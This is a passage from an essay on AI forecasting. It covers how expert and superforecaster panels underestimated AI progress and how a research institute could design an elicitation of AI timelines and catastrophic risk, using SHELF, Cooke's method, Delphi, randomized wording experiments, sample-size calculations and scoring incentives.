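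Some of that pessimism was about the prize rules. Many panellists who gave low probabilities pointed out that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before awarding a prize. They thought this made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. If the question requires the award, the 2027 forecast could still resolve as "no".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that its experts substantially underestimated progress on the programming test. This miss also needs careful interpretation because, as a reader noted in a comment below it, the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five.

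Forecasters' written reasons can also change how their forecasts should be read. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill, by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticises the institute's blog post for calling superforecasters the most bullish group when many panellists had written that an early win would mean little. They said that the test favours topics rich in data, such as weather and sport, and compares AI with people's forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in this, but the institute's own full report included these reasons. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests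 that even the 2028 forecast may have been too late.

Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026.

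Todd's ranking compares groups of people who also gave their forecasts in different ways, so it cannot show whether the way the organisers asked was to blame. Company leaders mostly made their forecasts in interviews and essays, with no scoring rule, no anonymity and a commercial interest in the answer. Their good result does not show that interviews are the best elicitation format, because they may have known more about what their companies were building, or their optimism may have happened to suit a period of fast progress.

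Participants underestimated AI progress both in the 2022 tournament, which used months of written debate, and in LEAP, which collects private answers without debate. This suggests a shared cause, most obviously that AI improved faster than most people thought likely. The misses are also correlated, because better reasoning models raised scores on mathematics and programming together. As with the AI Impacts milestones, a tally made this early favours people who expected fast progress.

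The format could still have made the forecast errors worse. For example, panellists saw a current FrontierMath score of 19% beside the question and may have stayed too close to it. To test this, the organisers would have to randomly assign panellists different background figures and compare their errors once the question resolved. LEAP has enough panellists and enough questions resolving within a year or two to do this.

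## Designing an elicitation of AI timelines and catastrophic risk

A research institute that wants new estimates of AI timelines and catastrophic risk first has to decide how it will use them, because a format that suits one purpose can work badly for another.

| Purpose | Format | Time per expert | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure what a field believes | One private questionnaire to a random sample | About 15 minutes | 85% of those invited did not answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey |
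| Get the best single estimate | Private estimates, exchange of reasons, private revisions | About three hours for a dozen questions | A fifth to a half of those who start |
| Find the causes of disagreement | Calls between opponents, who look for questions that would change their minds | 30 to 80 hours | Hard to predict, since organisers have hand-picked the participants |

Discussion would ruin the first kind of study because it changes the beliefs the study is meant to measure. The second kind needs some exchange of reasons because specialists in machine learning, security and policy know different things. In the third kind, a pooled number is nearly useless because it averages away the disagreement under study. An institute with all three aims can use the same people if it runs the three formats in that order.

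### Five steps

A design for the best single estimate could run like this:

1. Fix the outcome, threshold and date. The institute asks in what year AI will be able to do 90% of the tasks in at least 90 of 100 listed desk occupations, as well as a typical professional and at no greater cost. It also asks how likely AI is to cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within five years, before the end of 2050. The list lets testers settle the first question without arguing about the meaning of AGI, and the second keeps the 2022 tournament's threshold so that people can compare the answers.
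2. Collect private estimates. Experts answer before they see anyone else's number or any earlier forecast, because their errors will never be as independent again.
3. Exchange reasons. Experts do this in groups of five that have no contact with each other, so that one persuasive mistake cannot reach the whole panel.
4. Collect private revisions. Each expert answers again on a blank form, so that keeping an estimate takes as much effort as changing it, and nobody has to agree with the group.
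5. Publish both rounds. With every answer from each round, minus the names, readers can see how much of the final agreement existed before the exchange.

The catastrophe question also needs a rule for attributing deaths to AI, such as counting only those that would probably not have happened without it. Financial losses belong in a separate question.

Published manuals fill in much of the detail. The fullest one used here is the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). It recommends trying a questionnaire on three to five people who did not help to write it, and having them time themselves. For a risk model with dozens of quantities, it suggests starting with a rough estimate and a margin of error for each one. The organisers then vary each quantity within its margin, see how much the model's result changes,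 and save the careful elicitation for the quantities that affect the result most.

Remote experts also need training. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recounts that EFSA's first attempt at a Delphi study of probability distributions failed because experts had not read or not understood the emailed instructions. Staff would catch such problems by checking each expert's answer to a practice question before the expert could continue.

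O'Hagan helped develop SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which sets an order for the private questions. Experts first give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the quartiles. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and each quartile splits one of the halves in the same way. The facilitator then challenges the range by asking the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range.

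SHELF does not offer experts specific values in the private round, because the values act as anchors. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on training courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both than those asked about 2 million first. The date in a question about AI "by 2030" may anchor answers in the same way.

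Experts should also review the same evidence shortly before they give their estimates. SHELF provides this evidence in a dossier, which experts can add to before the elicitation. In an AI study, the dossier should leave out earlier estimates of the same risk, or the experts' first-round answers will partly reflect those estimates.

### Experiments to build in

Random assignment costs almost nothing once the panel exists, and it can answer three questions that earlier exercises left open.

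For the catastrophe question, half the experts answer with a percentage, to as many decimal places as they like, and half answer "1 in X". A random half of each group first sees a list of rare events with their probabilities. Comparing the four groups separates the effects of the scale and the list, which the 2022 public survey changed together.

For the timeline question, each expert first gives the probability that the milestone will ever happen. Half then give the probability that it will happen by 2030, 2040 and 2060, and the other half give the years by which the probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. The second form omits any probability above the expert's first answer, so that sceptics don't have to invent a year. After recording the answers, the software converts them to the other form and lets the expert correct them. Comparing the two groups' uncorrected answers measures the effect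 of wording, and the corrected answers go into the exchange.

For the exchange itself, the organisers randomly assign people to three arms:

- No exchange. Each expert spends an hour alone with the dossier and answers again.
- Written exchange. Groups of five post their reasons under pseudonyms.
- Video. Groups of five talk for an hour with a facilitator.

The first arm matters because all three groups will have had extra time to think and will have read the same AI news between rounds. Everyone should reserve an hour for a call before learning their arm. Otherwise busy people would drop out only from the video arm, and the arms would no longer be comparable. Several facilitators should share the calls, or the result may reflect one person's skill. Because video also removes anonymity, a difference between the last two arms could come from that or from the video format itself.

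### How many experts it takes

The calculation is easiest in natural log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because tripling the odds always adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. For example, tripling the odds takes an estimate of 5% to about 14%. If experts' answers have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 on this scale, about two thirds of the answers from a panel centred on 5% would lie between 0.7% and 28%, which seems realistic for AI catastrophe.

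To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 4}{1.21} \approx 52.$$

An arm that works in groups needs more people than one that works individually, because members who have talked to each other give similar answers. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance in answers that lies between groups. With $m$ people in each group, the required number of people is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the arm needs about 94 people.

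| Difference in odds | People per arm, working alone | Groups of five, correlation 0.2 | Groups of five, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 131 | 235 | 392 |
| Threefold | 52 | 94 | 156 |
| Fivefold | 24 | 44 | 73 |

The last column may be the more realistic one, since a good discussion makes a group's members agree.

At a correlation of 0.2, the three arms need 52, 95 and 95 people to finish, 242 in total. If a fifth drop out, as in the Delphi study with 272 experts, the institute has to start with about 310. If half drop out, as half the experts did in the 2022 tournament, it has to start with almost 500. Testing all three pairs of arms at a stricter significance level, to account for the three chances of a false positive, would raise the number who need to finish to about 320.

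Few panels are that large. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts, is barely large enough. Saeri and colleagues finished with 214, which is too few. The 2022 tournament started with 80 experts, enough to detect about a 3.5-fold difference between two wordings but far too few for the three arms. The human panel in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* had nine experts, and splitting them into two groups would reveal only differences of fortyfold or more. The AI Impacts surveys reach thousands of people, but each respondent spends about 15 minutes, which is enough time to test wordings but too little for an exchange.

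The wording experiments need fewer participants because they use first-round answers, which experts give before any discussion, so each expert counts as an independent observation. With 242 people split between two wordings, each wording gets 121, enough to detect about a twofold difference.

The private first round can also reduce the number of people the exchange experiment needs. Analysts can compare how far people moved from their own starting points, which removes most of the variation between people. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the remaining variance is $1-0.8^2$, or 36% of the original, and the arm without exchange needs 19 people instead of 52. Most of the remaining variance is movement that a group shares, so the correlation within groups will be higher. If the correlation within groups is 0.5, the other two arms need about 56 people each and the total falls to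 about 130. Both correlations are guesses, and a pilot with a few groups should check them before anyone relies on the smaller total.

The full version takes a little over 800 hours of experts' time, at three hours per expert and with some leaving after the first round. Fees would be about $190,000 at the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's rate of $167 for 44 minutes. EFSA allows five to ten weeks for each Delphi round, including two to four weeks for experts to reply, so the project would take two and a half to five months.

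### Scoring answers about 2050

The two main questions can't be scored in time to reward forecasters for accuracy. The other ten should therefore resolve within two years and cover adoption, regulation, accidents and investment as well as AI test scores. Test scores rise together, so ten questions about them might show only which arm had best guessed the overall pace of progress. Even with a varied set, accuracy would be weak evidence of who is right in the long run, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs.

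Prizes for the most accurate forecasters encourage exaggeration. Suppose fifty people all believe that an event has a 70% chance. If everyone reports 70%, each has one chance in fifty of winning the prize, but someone who reports 100% instead wins it outright 70% of the time. Paying everyone by a formula, such as $100 minus $100 times the Brier score (on the 0-to-1 scale), removes this incentive but penalizes carelessness only slightly. An expert who believes 70% and reports 80% loses an average of one dollar compared with reporting 70%, and one who believes 1% and reports 5% loses an average of 16 cents compared with reporting 1%. Such payments probably encourage effort more than precision, and they have almost no effect for very small probabilities.

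The institute can use metaprediction payments for the long-run questions. After recording their own estimate, experts predict the median first-round answer of another arm, whose members they have never talked to, and earn more the closer their prediction is. This shows whether people know how unusual their views are. An expert who is right when the rest of the field is wrong will lose money, so the payments should be small, and the institute should not use them to weight anyone's estimate.

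The institute can also test whether experts revise their estimates as they said they would. In the first round, experts say what their estimate of catastrophe would become if a particular event happened by 2029, and the institute asks them again in 2029. If the event has happened and their estimates have not changed, the estimates were probably not based on the reasons they gave.

### Where the manuals disagree

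EFSA describes three methods. In the Sheffield method, experts talk and agree on one distribution. In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, they do not discuss their estimates, and a formula gives more weight to those who did well on test questions. In Delphi, the organisers average the final answers with equal weights. EFSA leaves the choice to the organisers. Its working group included O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, who created SHELF, and Gene Rowe, who co-wrote the standard review of Delphi. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) describes courses for EFSA's staff and experts that still taught all three methods and added a semi-formal one.

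O'Hagan thinks nobody can say which method is most accurate, because a proper test would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to methods, and outcomes that become known. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared SHELF, Cooke's weights and equal weights in one elicitation for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, and SHELF did best. The study used one small panel, whose members answered the test questions individually and also discussed them under SHELF, so the group got a second look.

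Cooke's method has the most data behind it. Experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for several "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Each expert's weight is proportional to

$$w_i = C_i \times I_i,$$

where $I_i$ rewards narrow ranges and $C_i$ measures calibration. Experts whose $C_i$ falls below a cut-off get no weight. The calibration score comes from a chi-squared test, and is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

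The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Suppose that for ten seed questions one expert's intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers, and another's contain 3, 2, 3 and 2. The first expert's calibration score is about 0.68. The second's is about 0.014, because half of the true answers fell outside their 90% ranges. Even if the second expert's ranges score twice as high for narrowness, the first expert gets 96% of the weight.

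Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, applied this to 49 studies with 516 experts. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, and the weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 42 studies. The weighted panels did better because their ranges were narrower, though they were somewhat less well calibrated. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed the usual 5% test of calibration, which suggests that expertise does not eliminate overconfidence.

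The weights can be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight under at least one selection of 13 seed questions, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it. O'Hagan also objects that these tests show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. The chi-squared test also treats seed questions as independent, which questions about AI progress are not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for dependence.

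The manuals disagree on smaller points as well:

- Cooke's method characterises uncertainty by the 5th and 95th percentiles, and SHELF by the quartiles. O'Hagan asked people how long a taxi to Heathrow might take. Their first upper limit averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a value they were 95% sure of or one they were almost certain of, so people may not hear much difference between "95%" and "very likely".
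- EFSA wants at least ten seed questions for each discipline. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.
- EFSA prefers six to ten experts in a Sheffield workshop, and O'Hagan four to eight.
- O'Hagan wants an experienced facilitator. According to the website of SHELF, an untrained one who follows its documents carefully should manage.

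SHELF also asks the group for the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. O'Hagan reports that groups have never failed to agree on one. That is impressive for a forecast of health needs, but two camps that put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.12% and 20% might agree on a figure that neither can defend. The video groups could answer this question after their private revisions, so the institute can keep and compare both results.

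For AI, the main results should be the equally weighted first and second rounds, with performance-weighted results added as a supplement once the near-term questions resolve. Weights based on ten questions about the next two years would let a few people dominate the panel's estimate for 2050, on evidence that has little bearing on 2050. Cooke found that combining experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median cut prediction error by 29% compared with averaging their best guesses, while performance weights cut it by 58%. An institute that asks for ranges can therefore get half of the gain without any seed questions.

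### A checklist for reading someone else's survey

- Find the exact event, threshold and date. A "catastrophe" may mean a million deaths, 800 million, or a $100 billion loss.
- Check whether the figure is conditional, like a median year for AGI that assumes AGI will happen.
- Look at the answer form. See whether respondents could enter 0.01% or "never", and how many categories shared the 100%.
- Find out what respondents saw first, such as earlier forecasts, a current value or other people's answers.
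- Compare the numbers invited, starting and finishing, and check that any change between rounds covers the same people.
- Ask for the first-round answers, since a narrow final range may show only that the panel converged.
- See which average produced the headline. When the mean is three times the median, a few high answers are doing most of the work.
- Read confidence intervals as statements about sampling, not about accuracy.
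- Before accepting a trend, check that the wording stayed the same from one year to the next.
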